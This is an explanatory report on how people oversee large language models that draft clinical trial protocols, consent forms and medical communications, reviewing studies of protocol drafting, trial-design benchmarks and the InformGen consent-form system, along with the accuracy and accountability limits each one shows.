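# Human oversight of generative AI in clinical trial design, informed consent and medical communications

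## The three tasks and who is already responsible for them

In drug development, human oversight of generative AI means the arrangements by which named people can check, correct, reject and answer for what an AI system produces. The systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. Drug companies use them for three writing tasks: planning a clinical trial, asking people to take part, and reporting the results to doctors, patients and the public. TechTarget's *5 emerging AI/ML trends in clinical research*, which covers a 2026 report by the trial-services company WCG, describes tools that draft trial plans and consent forms, check for missing regulatory elements and answer staff questions about a trial. Human experts still take part in the review.

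People were responsible for these documents long before generative AI existed. Their duties come mainly from ICH E6(R3), the third revision of an international standard known as Good Clinical Practice. Drug regulators and the industry agree on such guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The current text in Europe is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (EMA, 2026). Most of it took effect in July 2025, and an annex on matters such as remote data collection follows in January 2027. The US Food and Drug Administration issued E6(R3) as final guidance in September 2025 (FDA, 2025), though such guidance is not legally binding in the United States (Bieze, *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*, 2025). Regulators have begun to write rules specifically for AI, but the duties in E6(R3) apply whatever tool a company writes with.

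### From protocol to published results

A company with a new tablet for rheumatoid arthritis might want to compare it with a placebo in 400 adults at 30 hospitals. The company would be the sponsor, which means it takes responsibility for starting, managing and financing the trial. Its first document would be the protocol, which sets the trial's question, participants, treatments, measurements and analysis.

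A medical writer usually assembles the protocol from material that colleagues supply. A physician proposes the dose and the side effects that should stop treatment. A statistician works out how many participants the trial needs and how to analyse the results. Under FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), a companion ICH guideline, a qualified statistician is responsible for all statistical work and is one of the people who approve the protocol. The schedule of assessments is a table showing which procedures each participant undergoes at each visit. A wrong entry can send hundreds of participants for an unnecessary blood test or omit a necessary one.

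An authorised person then signs for the sponsor. At each hospital, the investigator who leads the trial there reviews the protocol and signs to confirm agreement. The protocol also goes to the regulator and to an ethics committee, which in the United States is an institutional review board (IRB). E6(R3) recommends that the committee have at least five members, including one whose main interest lies outside medical science and one with no tie to the hospital. Only members independent of both the sponsor and the investigator should vote, and nobody should enter the trial before the committee approves it. The sponsor is responsible for any design mistake that all these people miss. It may hand any of its work to a contractor, but under EMA's text it keeps ultimate responsibility for the participants' safety and the reliability of the data.

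The next task is the consent form, which tells prospective participants what the trial involves, its risks and their rights. The sponsor often gives hospitals a template, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Informed Consent for Clinical Investigations* (2023), and each hospital adds its own details. The ethics committee reviews the form and can require more information than the standard list does. According to BakerHostetler's *FDA Issues Informed Consent Guidance for IRBs, Clinical Investigators and Sponsors*, the FDA's view is that sponsors, investigators and IRBs share responsibility for an adequate form. The investigator, or a staff member they delegate to, goes through the form with the patient, answers questions and signs it alongside the patient. By signing, that person attests that the patient agreed freely, received an accurate explanation and apparently understood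 it.

When the trial ends, the statistician's team runs the planned analysis and documents quality control of the programming, and a medical writer drafts the trial report for regulators. The sponsor should also publish the results and give them to the investigators. If participants receive a summary, under E6(R3) it should be non-promotional and written in language a layperson can understand. A summary of results written for the public is called a lay summary.

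The third task, medical communications, includes journal articles, answers to doctors' questions and advertising. Named authors are responsible for a journal article. For most other material, the company relies on medical, legal and regulatory review, an internal procedure in which specialists from those three fields approve a text before it reaches doctors or patients. An outside ethics committee reviews a consent form before patients read it, but the company usually approves a leaflet for doctors itself, without outside review.

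### How a model drafts, and how it goes wrong

Suppose the sponsor asks an LLM to draft the arthritis consent form. Staff give it the protocol, a template and instructions. If there is too much text, software can search the documents and give the LLM only the passages that seem relevant. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, and its output often cites those passages.

The model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes how probable each candidate is, given the instructions, the passages and the text so far. The software adds one of the more probable candidates to the text and repeats the step. Good source passages make faithful wording more probable. This procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the source, but developers can add a separate check that does.

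The model may omit a fact because the search missed a passage, because it dropped a rare side effect when condensing a long list, or because the fact was never in the documents. Fabrication, often called hallucination, is a statement or reference that has no basis in the model's sources. The model produces it by the same process as a correct sentence. For example, consent forms in the training text nearly always have a sentence about treatment or compensation under a heading about injuries. If the template has such a heading, the model is likely to write a similar sentence, whether or not the sponsor has promised anything.

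*Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a narrative review, reports a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote patient-friendly summaries of consent forms for cancer trials. The model made errors where it elaborated beyond the source text. A careful reader can challenge a fabricated sentence, but needs a list of what the summary should include to notice an omission.

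### Why these tasks may need people

A task is high-context if its right answer depends on facts, trade-offs or responsibilities that are not all in the documents the model receives. Writing protocols, consent forms and accounts of results is high-context work to some degree. The argument that such work needs sustained human judgement usually combines three claims, which should be assessed separately because different evidence would count against each.

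One claim is that the documents lack facts the draft needs. E6(R3) requires a consent form to explain, where applicable, what compensation or treatment a participant can get after an injury in the trial, what expenses to expect and whom to contact. But it lets the sponsor leave insurance and financing out of the protocol if a separate agreement covers them, and put details about individual hospitals on separate pages. A model given the whole arthritis protocol may therefore still lack information about who pays if the tablet damages someone's liver, even though somebody at the company knows.

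This claim depends on what the model is given, so a sponsor can weaken it by supplying the insurance agreement and the list of contacts. But some relevant facts are not in any file. A nurse may know, for example, that patients with stiff hands cannot manage an eight o'clock appointment. Such knowledge is a good reason for the advice in EMA's text that sponsors consider input from patients and healthcare professionals when they write protocols and consent materials.

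Another claim is that some choices weigh one person's interests against another's. One example is whether the arthritis trial should admit people with reduced kidney function. Admitting them would let future doctors know whether the tablet suits such patients. It would also expose these participants to a drug that their bodies might clear slowly, and it could make the estimate of the drug's effect less precise. E9 advises sponsors to relax entry criteria as far as possible in confirmatory trials (the later trials meant to give firm evidence) while keeping the participants similar enough for a precise estimate. E6(R3) adds that sponsors should not exclude groups unnecessarily, that expected benefits must justify the risks, and that the participants' welfare prevails over the interests of science and society. This guidance does not determine what kidney test result should exclude someone from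 the trial.

More documents would not settle the matter either. A model can set out the options, perhaps more completely than a tired committee would, but somebody still has to decide how much extra risk to ask of these patients for the sake of later ones. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, argues that consent also takes clinical judgement, sensitivity to context and recognition of a patient's vulnerability, and that current AI systems cannot reliably reproduce these. The claim about interests calls for human judgement only where such a choice occurs, which may be in a few lines of a hundred-page protocol.

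The remaining claim is that someone must be accountable. If the consent form left out the risk to the liver and a participant then suffers liver damage, that participant needs a person or institution that is obliged to explain the omission, pay compensation and correct the form. The investigator's signature on the form is an attestation, which a program cannot give. E6(R3) allows sponsors to transfer work to a service provider, but it defines a service provider as a person or organisation, and an LLM is neither. On the natural reading, a sponsor that drafts with an LLM has transferred nothing and is as responsible for the draft as if its own staff had written it. *From Prompt to Drug*, which advocates largely autonomous drug discovery, concedes that accountability and legal responsibility cannot pass to AI systems.

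Someone would need to be accountable even if the model never made an error. That person doesn't have to read everything, just as a chief executive answers for thousands of documents that he or she has never read, but should have some real power over the result. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of law and ethics, calls control meaningful when the user has enough competence, time, information and authority, as well as an effective alternative to the system. The review also describes an accountability gap, which opens when every party assumes that another will catch the error. This could happen with the arthritis protocol, with or without AI, because a writer, a physician, a statistician, 30 investigators and an ethics committee all read it.

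### The case for less review

Critics of heavy review argue from the flaws in what people already write. International expert groups worked on E6(R3), yet ICH had to correct errors in its cross-references in October 2025 and made further typographical corrections in June 2026. The errors were trivial, but they got through several rounds of expert reading. It is therefore fairer to compare a model's draft with a human draft of the same document, including the human draft's omissions and copied errors.

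Review also takes time, while patients and investors wait for the drug. TechTarget cites an estimate that cutting a year from clinical development can add more than $400 million to the present value of a sponsor's portfolio. The models may also be able to do design work. *Large Language Models in Surgery*, a review, points to early research in which AI-generated trial designs matched conventional design criteria. But experts guided the models in that research, and the same review reports that models working without supervision still omit studies and wrongly include others when they gather evidence.

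*Responsible Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Research Professionals*, a white paper from about 2024 by the Association of Clinical Research Professionals (ACRP), predicts that the need for a person in the process will diminish in many areas, "but perhaps not all and perhaps not soon". It compares AI with the abacus, the slide rule and the calculator, which people came to trust as they proved reliable.

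The comparison with calculators works well for the missing facts, because a draft is either right or wrong about them and a company can count each new model's errors. It fits the kidney question poorly, because there is no agreed answer by which to count errors. A responsible person still has to sign and be accountable, although a better model changes how much that person needs to read first.

### Forms of oversight

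"Human in the loop" means that a person must act on an output before anyone uses it. In the strictest version, a person must approve every output, as when an ethics committee reviews a consent form or a company reviews each of its advertisements. This suits documents that are few and consequential. The work grows with every page the model produces, and approval protects patients only if the approvers notice mistakes. Experiments can test whether they do.

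A sponsor can instead have its people step in at chosen points in the work. In the arthritis trial, the physician and the statistician might settle the dose, the main measurement and the entry criteria before the model drafts anything, then return when the schedule of assessments is complete. This applies their judgement to the contested choices. The weakness is that errors made between checkpoints can carry forward. If a visit drops out of the schedule, it will also be missing from the consent form that the model later drafts from that schedule.

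Sampling means that reviewers read only a portion of the output. It suits large volumes of similar text, such as answers to doctors' questions. If 20 of 1,000 answers in a month are wrong and a reviewer reads 50 at random, the sample will contain one wrong answer on average, and there is about a 35% chance that it will contain none. Sampling over several months gives a fair estimate of how often the system fails, but it is a poor way to stop an individual harmful answer.

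Monitoring after release relies on complaints, corrections and repeated tests to find problems with a text or tool. Ethics committees already do something similar when they review a running trial at intervals that depend on its risk. AI gives companies another reason to monitor. The editorial *Generative AI and large language models in medicine* notes that model updates make a system unstable over time, so a company's test results for one version may not hold for the next. But monitoring finds an error only after someone has encountered it, which for a consent form means after people have signed. The sponsor and the investigators must then judge whether participants need to consent again, and the ethics committee has to approve the revised form before anyone uses it.

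A company can combine these forms of oversight, and E6(R3) contains a rough method for choosing among them, although the method is meant for trial risks in general. The sponsor considers how likely a harm is, how easily someone would detect it and how much it would affect participants or the results. A missing liver warning in a consent form is hard to detect and could cause grave harm, which is a reason to have a person approve every consent form. ACRP's contributors similarly see little need for a person to supervise an AI system that sorts email, but a clear need when a model reads a pathology report to decide whether a patient may enter a trial.

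## Drafting a trial protocol: the Boston Consulting Group retrieval study

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy that advises large drug companies, tested whether GPT-4 would draft better trial protocols if given documents containing facts it might lack. *From RAGs to riches* (Markey, El-Mansouri and colleagues, 2024) compared protocol sections that GPT-4 wrote unaided with sections it wrote using these documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The version published in the journal *Clinical Trials* in 2025 gave more detail on the scoring. The results are dated, since GPT-4 is from 2023, but they remain useful because the team scored the wording of a draft separately from its clinical content.

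### What GPT-4 wrote with and without retrieval

The team asked GPT-4 to write two sections of a protocol: the eligibility criteria, which set out who may enter a trial, and the endpoints, the measurements that show whether the treatment worked. Each short prompt named the section, the disease and the trial phase, and told GPT-4 to focus on FDA guidance. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the team generated every section five times. Across 14 diseases, GPT-4 wrote 140 sections without retrieval and 140 with it.

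For the second set, the software could search regulatory guidance, the database behind the US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and scientific papers. An LLM decided which of these to consult and passed the results on for the final draft. The average scores were as follows.

| What the team scored | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical thinking and logic (do endpoints and criteria match the guidelines?) | 41.4% | 79.7% |
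| References (do they exist, and are they correct and appropriate?) | no score | 78.6% |
| Medical and clinical terminology | over 99% | over 99% |
| Relevance to the disease, phase and objectives | 82.0% | 79.1% |

GPT-4 alone has no score for references because it could not look any up. Its terminology was almost perfect, and its text mostly suited the disease and trial phase, but it scored below 50% on clinical content. For a phase 3 tuberculosis trial, it proposed excluding people with HIV, diabetes, liver disease or kidney disease. But the FDA advises sponsors to include people with HIV, because so many tuberculosis patients have it, and to include people with the other three conditions if feasible.

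Retrieval nearly doubled the score for clinical thinking. The gain was largest for eligibility criteria, from about 33% to 86%, while the score for endpoints rose from about 50% to 73%. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the differences in clinical thinking remained statistically significant, so the slight fall in relevance may be due to chance.

The "clinical thinking and logic" score measured how closely a section followed regulatory guidance, which is narrower than the name suggests. Retrieval gave the model that same guidance, so the second test resembled an open-book exam. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could find and apply a written rule, but weaker evidence about choices that no guideline settles, such as the kidney threshold in the arthritis trial. Even with retrieval, the drafts lost about a fifth of the marks.

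The requests also never named a drug, so eligibility criteria could score well without accounting for how the treatment works or which organ it might damage. Markey and colleagues acknowledge that their drafts would need refinement for a particular treatment. They also scored each section separately, so if one section admitted people who could not walk and another measured walking distance, neither would necessarily lose marks.

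### How far to trust the scores

GPT-4 did much of the marking itself. The team gave it a list of requirements and asked for a yes or no on each, and human experts did the rest. *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology*, a January 2026 study by Hauptman, Copley and colleagues, found that models can be lenient markers. Ten LLMs and one human team each wrote a proposal for a study of light therapy for psoriasis. Six physicians scored all 11 from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written which, and the LLMs scored them too. On average, the LLMs' scores were 1.9 points higher than the physicians' for both accuracy and comprehensiveness.

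That is a reason to trust the difference between the two columns more than the figures in either, since the same marker scored both. The BCG scores are not necessarily too high by a similar amount, because yes-or-no questions about specific requirements leave less room for lenient marking than a five-point scale.

The BCG team made no comparison with human-written sections because, it said, human writers vary too much to provide a standard. Hauptman and colleagues did compare models with one human-written proposal. The physicians gave the human proposal 5.0 for accuracy and the best model, OpenAI's o1, 3.5. The human proposal took more than ten working days, while the models took under two minutes each. One proposal is a very small sample of human work, though, and most human drafts presumably would not receive full marks from all six physicians, as this one did.

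BCG employees wrote the retrieval study and BCG paid for it. They report that in their work with clients, a first draft takes minutes instead of days or weeks, and the total time for writing and review falls by 25% to 50% or more. The overall saving is smaller because experts always have to review the draft. Chris Meier, a co-author, told the trade publication Clinical Trials Arena that LLM drafts reach about 80% to 90% quality and that human oversight can easily bring them to 100%.

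"Easily" is doubtful, because nothing in the draft marks the sentences that are wrong. The tuberculosis exclusions look like those in many other protocols, and a reviewer would question them only after recalling the FDA's advice or thinking about who gets tuberculosis. The study measured the drafts before review, so it has no evidence on how many of the remaining errors reviewers find.

### Later tests of design choices

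In *Large Language Models in Randomized Controlled Trials Design*, Jin, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, on 20 real late-phase trials. They gave it each trial's title, summary, condition and treatment, and asked it to design the rest. All 20 trials had been published or registered after the model's training ended, so it was unlikely to have memorised them. A pharmacist and an anaesthetist compared its designs with the originals. Its designs matched 93% of the treatment and comparison groups and 88% of the age and sex requirements, but only 55% of the eligibility criteria and 53% of the outcome measurements.

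The 93% is less impressive than it looks, because the model's input already included the treatment, and a trial's title or summary often names the comparator, which is what the new treatment is compared with. Leaving out a criterion did not lower the 55%, because Jin and colleagues divided the number of matching criteria by the number the model listed.

A design that differs from the original trial's isn't always wrong. The two experts also rated the designs for qualities such as safety and clinical accuracy, and GPT-4 Turbo's designs scored about as well as the human ones. For the ten trials that were registered but had no published results, the experts gave these ratings without knowing the original designs.

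A much larger test has a similar problem. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and developing large language models using one million clinical trials*, turned trial records into multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the original treatment groups 89.0% of the time, the original eligibility criteria 84.4% and the original endpoint 69.1%. Small models that the team had trained on trial records scored higher, with up to 78.2% on endpoints. Picking an option from a list is easier than writing one, and an answer counts as correct if it matches what the earlier trial did. If past tuberculosis trials excluded people with HIV, a model that had learned to exclude them would score well.

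*TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, using 617 early cancer trials that looked for a suitable dose, typically by treating a few patients at a time and raising the dose if the side effects allowed. The models had to choose the statistical method that governs those decisions. The FDA used to accept a search for the highest tolerable dose but now wants one that weighs benefit as well as harm, so many old designs are poor examples to follow. The team therefore based the answer key on current methods instead of past practice, writing a decision tree and having experienced statisticians check its answers.

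They then varied the information they gave the models. The outline was a short account of the trial's background and aims. Protocol details came straight from the trial documents and registry. Inferred factors were unstated facts that an expert could work out from the documents. In some runs the models also received the decision tree and had to answer its questions one by one. The table shows how often three of the five models chose a method from the right group.

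| Information the model received | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 43.6% | 26.4% | 24.8% |
| Outline and protocol details | 60.1% | 55.2% | 59.8% |
| Outline, details and decision tree | 65.3% | 63.9% | 83.8% |
| Outline, details and inferred factors | 72.5% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| Outline, details, inferred factors and decision tree | 79.4% | 89.5% | 95.5% |

When the models worked through the decision tree, they made more mistakes on one inferred factor, whether side effects appear late relative to the pace of enrolment, than on all the other questions combined. Suppose doctors need to observe each patient for 42 days and a new patient arrives every seven days. Six more patients will have arrived by the time the first patient's observation ends, so the trial needs a method that can use incomplete observations. If patients arrive every 14 days, only three more will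 have arrived, and a standard method is enough. Tang and colleagues put the dividing line at four patients, unless the protocol fixes when the dose may rise.

Models also confused trials of two new doses with trials that add one new drug to an established treatment. People find this distinction hard too. Experts preparing the answer key rechecked the 51 trials initially labelled as combination designs and moved 31 of them to the single-drug group.

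### Whether newer models closed the gap

Newer models have closed part of the gap. Given only the outline and the protocol details, Claude Opus 5 did no better than o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. All three models in the table did worse than a program that always named the most common group of methods, which would have been right at least 69% of the time. When also given the inferred factors, Claude Opus 5 made much better use of these relevant facts than o3 and scored 18 percentage points higher.

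Claude Opus 5 reached 83.8% from the protocol details alone when the decision tree prompted it to consider each factor in turn. A company could write down its statisticians' questions once and use them for every trial, which weakens the argument that such knowledge has to stay in people's heads.

The gain was mostly in common designs. Tang and colleagues also calculated a score that gives each group of methods equal weight, regardless of how many trials it contains. On that measure, Claude Opus 5 got 49.9% with the tree and the protocol details, slightly below o3's 55.2%, and 76.4% with everything. These figures are unstable because two of the groups contain only one trial each, but they matter because sponsors would most want help with unusual trials. The answer key came from the same tree that the models received, so the 95.5% in the last row mainly measures whether a model can follow instructions.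 Ying Yuan, a co-author, also helped invent the method that the tree recommends most often, although the models got credit for any method in the right group.

None of these later teams repeated BCG's tasks with a 2026 model. A current model with retrieval may well follow FDA guidance more closely than GPT-4 did, but these tests don't show by how much.

### Choosing the number of participants

Sample size looks like the most mechanical of the design choices, because there is a formula for it. Suppose the arthritis trial counts how many patients have a flare of their disease within six months. The sponsor expects flares in 30% of patients on placebo and hopes that the tablet will reduce this to 20%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it is real (the trial's power), and a 5% risk of finding a difference in either direction when there is none (a two-sided 5% test). With two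 groups of equal size, the number of people in each is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the flare rates in the two groups. The 7.84 comes from the chosen risks of error: 1.96 for the 5% test plus 0.84 for the 80% power makes 2.80, and the square of that is 7.84. The square brackets contain the natural variability of the results. For 30% and 20%, they come to 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37, and the difference squared is 0.01. So n is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, which rounds up to 291 people per group.

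If the sponsor wants to detect a smaller benefit, a fall from 30% to 25%, the value in brackets hardly changes, at 0.3975, but the squared difference falls to 0.0025. The trial then needs 1,247 people per group. Halving the difference raises the total from 582 people to 2,494, more than four times as many. The 400 people in the original plan would be enough to detect a fall from 30% to about 18%.

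LLMs could do calculations like this fairly well even in early 2025. Sebo and Wang (2025), in *ChatGPT's performance in sample size estimation*, tested GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o on 24 textbook problems that included all the necessary figures. The average error was between 3% and 5%, and the models underestimated the number of participants more often than they overestimated it. Ordinary statistical software doesn't make these errors, and a current LLM can run that software.

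The formula requires a value for p₂, which depends on the difference worth detecting. A fall from 30% to 25% spares one patient in 20 a flare. That might justify taking a cheap and harmless tablet, but not one that sometimes injures the liver. The larger trial would also give placebo to 1,247 people instead of 291 and would probably take longer. The smaller trial could easily miss a modest benefit that many patients would want. The sponsor's physician and statistician have to justify their choice to the ethics committee and to the people they ask to take part.

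### What people notice that a draft may miss

A physician who treats arthritis may know that the 30% figure is out of date. Suppose flares have become less common since the published trials, and only 20% of today's patients on placebo would have one. If the tablet still prevents a third of flares, the trial needs 487 people per group. With 291 per group, its chance of detecting the benefit falls from 80% to about 58%. The draft would cite its source for the 30% correctly, so checking the references would not reveal the problem. Giving the model recent hospital records, which would show the current rate, could fix this particular error, but only if somebody suspected the old figure and looked for the records.

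Das, Kero and colleagues (2026) show the value of such a suspicion in *POET*. They hid one eligibility criterion at a time from the lists of real trials and asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to supply it. The model's first suggestion averaged 0.73 for common criteria and 0.15 for rare ones, on a similarity scale from 0 to 3. When the researchers named the general category of the missing criterion, such as laboratory tests or previous treatments, the averages rose to 1.77 and 0.50. Two clinicians rated a sample without knowing which suggestions were made with the hint, and their ratings followed a similar pattern.

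Some of the low scores understate the model's performance, because it may have suggested a sensible criterion other than the hidden one. The researchers also took the category from the hidden criterion. In real work nobody has that criterion, so a physician has to notice that the list has too few criteria on, for example, earlier treatments.

The statistician can see how the parts of a design depend on each other. If the physician relaxes the kidney criterion, for example, the trial may need more participants. If side effects appear late, the schedule has to allow time to observe them. Much of this reasoning follows rules, and the results with the decision tree suggest that a model can apply many of them when it has the right questions, but the statistician also has to notice when a trial does not fit the tree.

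Staff at the trial sites know whether there are enough suitable patients. With 30 hospitals, the smaller trial needs about 19 people from each and the larger one about 83. A hospital that sees 50 suitable patients a year, half of whom decline, would need more than three years to find 83. The sponsor can ask the sites for these numbers and give them to the model, but they are estimates, and a good research nurse will know which colleagues tend to overestimate. For *TrialDesignBench*, when a protocol didn't settle the pace of enrolment, Tang and colleagues calculated it from the registry's start and completion dates, an advantage no planner has.

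Human writers also often fail to use what sites know. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) cites earlier research reporting that sponsors amend 76% of protocols at least once and that a phase 3 amendment costs a median of $535,000. These amendments often change eligibility criteria. In an analysis of 28,561 trials that stopped early, 36.7% stopped because they had too few participants. A model that flagged an unrealistic criterion before the first patient enrolled would save money even if the rest of its draft were mediocre.

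Ro and Abbasi-Asl also tested LLMs with the missing context supplied. They gave the models a trial's original eligibility criteria and the protocol document containing the amendment, then asked for the revised criteria. The best performer, GPT-4o from 2024, averaged 3.0 out of 4, where 3 means largely equivalent to the real revision and 4 means fully equivalent. GPT-4o also did the grading, although its scores agreed well with those of ten experts. The task is demanding because the model must find every relevant change in documents averaging 134,000 characters and apply each one exactly. A newer model would probably do better. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) covers a different task, in which agents convert finished protocols into data rather than write new text.

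A patient representative may object to the trial's question. Someone with arthritis might say that flares matter less to them than being too tired to work, and that the trial should measure fatigue. They can also say whether six months on placebo is tolerable, and whether they would take another daily tablet if it spared one person in 20 a flare. The designs in these studies never received that kind of criticism. Clinicians rated the designs for Jin, Hauptman, Das and their colleagues, and statisticians rated them for Tang and colleagues.

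Interviews and surveys can record some of this in documents, and a model could summarise a hundred patient interviews more thoroughly than a busy project team would. If 60 of the patients wanted the trial to measure fatigue and 40 wanted it to measure flares, the summary would show the split accurately. The sponsor would still have to choose the main endpoint and explain the choice to the patients who wanted the other one.

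## Drafting a consent form from a protocol: InformGen

Once the sponsor has settled the protocol, writing the consent form mostly means transferring facts from it. The protocol usually contains the number of visits, the blood tests and the known side effects, but these may be scattered over a hundred pages, some in tables. A mistake in the form misleads everyone who signs it.

*InformGen* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides drafting a consent form into steps and lets a person correct the source material before the model writes. The system runs on GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both OpenAI models from 2024. In an earlier test that the paper cites, models including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were asked for a finished form and covered fewer than a third of the required risks, procedural details and preparatory instructions.

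Much of the research on LLMs and consent concerns existing forms. *Large Language Models in Informed Consent* (Bierer, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven uses, including plain-language rewriting, translation and chatbots, but not drafting a form from the protocol.

### How InformGen builds a draft

InformGen starts with the FDA's 2023 guidance on informed consent and the hospital's own template, both of which stay the same from one trial to the next. The software turns them into rules and attaches each rule to a section of the form. One rule for the section on duration is that participants should learn how many visits to expect and roughly how much time the study will take.

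The software then converts the protocol to plain text, splits it at the headings and indexes the pieces for searching. When the LLM drafts a section, it first uses the protocol's table of contents to choose where to search. This is retrieval-augmented generation with a more careful search than usual. Searches of long protocols still tend to miss details, so InformGen extracts two tables separately.

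One table is the schedule of assessments. GPT-4o, which can read images of pages, finds the schedule, pairs each procedure with its visits, and rebuilds the table as a spreadsheet. The other table lists each procedure with its risks, how likely they are and any notes. For the arthritis trial, the schedule might show a liver test at weeks 2, 4 and 8, and the risk table might list bruising from the blood draw.

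A person can check both tables before InformGen writes any of the form. Each entry links to the protocol, so the person can compare it with the original and correct it. InformGen then uses the approved tables for every consent form in that trial. In a trial with 30 hospitals, any correction or missed error in the tables affects 30 forms.

Finally, the software breaks the schedule into visits and groups the risks by procedure, and the model expands this material into readable text with links to the passages it used. Reviewers can follow the links to check a doubtful sentence quickly. The tables are more useful for finding omissions, since reviewers can look for each row in the form. With the simpler system that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, reviewers often had to proofread the whole protocol to find what was missing.

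### Following the rules and getting the facts right

To test InformGen, the team collected protocols and consent forms for 900 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov. They chose mainly cancer trials because those forms were better formatted and followed the regulations more closely, so the results are a weaker guide to trials for other diseases. The comparison system used the same models with ordinary retrieval and general instructions for each section.

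The test covered four sections of the form and 18 FDA rules. GPT-4o judged whether each draft met each rule. To measure factual accuracy, it took up to five key facts per section from the trial's human-written form and checked whether the draft got them right. The table gives the results of this automatic marking.

| Section of the form | Rules | Rules met: InformGen | Rules met: simpler system | Facts correct: InformGen | InformGen's lead on facts |
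|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 2 | near 100% | near 100% | not scored | not scored |
| Duration | 2 | near 100% | near 100% | below the other two sections | not significant |
| Procedures | 5 | near 100% | 82–90% | over 85% | about 30 points |
| Risks and discomforts | 9 | near 100% | 73–75% | over 85% | about 10 points |

InformGen could consult the rules as it wrote, while the simpler system had only general guidance. BCG's retrieval study similarly let the model consult reference material. The result is still useful to a sponsor, who can supply the same rules. The simpler system often failed to say which procedures were experimental, which patients need to know to tell the research apart from their ordinary care.

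The scores for factual accuracy were less certain. On 100 trials that people also marked, InformGen got about 75% of the facts about procedures right, well below the figure of over 85% for all 900 trials. The simpler system got 30% right on the same 100 trials.

A consent form can meet every rule and still be wrong, because most of the rules concern what kind of information it contains. Suppose the arthritis protocol has nine clinic visits over six months, and the draft tells patients to expect six visits of about an hour each. A judge who compares the draft only with the rules would pass it, because it gives a duration, a number of visits and a time estimate. Someone has to check it against the protocol to find the three missing visits before patients arrange time off work for only six.

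Other rules require judgement. The FDA expects a form to describe the likely risks and the serious ones, but not every possible risk, especially if the length would overwhelm the reader. If two of 3,000 earlier patients had a liver injury, somebody has to decide whether that belongs in the form and how to word it. An LLM that answers "met" or "not met" may answer "met" because the draft lists risks, even if this one is missing.

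The accuracy score also measures only how many of the chosen facts the draft got right, so it misses mistakes about other facts and fabricated sentences that don't contradict the chosen ones. It treats the human-written form as correct, although people make mistakes in these forms too. The four sections leave out compensation for injury, which the arthritis sponsor might have put in a separate insurance agreement. InformGen's scores therefore don't show how it would handle a fact that is missing from the protocol.

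Some of the errors reflect the same problem on a smaller scale. Many errors about duration arose because it was unclear what counted as active participation, and others came from mistakes in converting the protocol to text. Accuracy on duration also fell sharply when the protocol had fewer than ten pages, and a better search cannot find a visit schedule that the protocol leaves out. InformGen was more accurate than the simpler system in 70% to 80% of phase 1 to 3 trials, but in only 54.4% of trials that were in phase 4 or had no stated phase, many of which had short protocols.

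GPT-4o-mini also had trouble calculating durations. A 2026 model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it would still have to guess what an unclear protocol meant.

### What the person contributed

All these results came from InformGen working alone. In a further test on 20 trials, people corrected the schedule and the risk table before the model wrote the drafts. Human evaluators compared these drafts with those from the simpler system, which had no human help. InformGen's drafts were more accurate by 15 to 30 percentage points.

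The system with a person also had the extracted tables, the more careful search and the explicit rules, so the comparison does not isolate the person's contribution. To do that, Wang and colleagues would have needed a third set of drafts, from InformGen alone on the same 20 trials. The earlier scores suggest that the software accounts for a large part of the gain in the section on procedures, where InformGen was already far ahead without help. The person may have mattered more in the section on duration, where InformGen had no significant lead alone but did much better with corrected tables. The earlier scores came from different trials, so subtracting one set from the other would not show how much the person added.

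The final score is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues put accuracy with human help at "over 90%" in the abstract and "up to 90%" in the results, then give a range of 80% to 95% in the discussion. The range may reflect differences between sections and between the two models, but "up to 90%" cannot be right if any of those scores reached 95%. About 90% is a reasonable working figure, but it comes from only 20 trials. The team did not measure how much time the system saves and calls for a larger study to do so.

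Consent Crafter, a pilot tool at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), drafts a consent form from a protocol for a person to review and revise. Nelson, Topaloglu and Gulley (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation in Clinical Research*, report that drafting takes about three minutes. The tool labels the result a first draft that will need changes, puts official guidance in comments beside the text and highlights places where someone must make a decision. The comments and highlights are a sensible way to direct a reviewer's attention to the choices in a long document, but they will not reveal an error in a sentence that the tool has no reason to highlight, such as a wrong number of visits. The presentation gives no accuracy figures.

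### From accurate facts to accurate forms

A patient reads the whole form, so the average accuracy of its facts can overstate how reliable the form is. If each fact has probability *p* of being correct and errors are independent, the probability that all *n* facts are correct is *pⁿ*. At 90% accuracy, this is 59% for five facts and 21% for fifteen facts, five in each of the three scored sections.

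| Accuracy per fact | All 5 facts correct | All 15 facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 4% |
| 90% | 59% | 21% |
| 95% | 77% | 46% |
| 99% | 95% | 86% |

At 90% accuracy per fact, about four in five forms would have at least one of the fifteen facts wrong or missing. For nine in ten forms to have no such errors, each fact would have to be right about 99.3% of the time.

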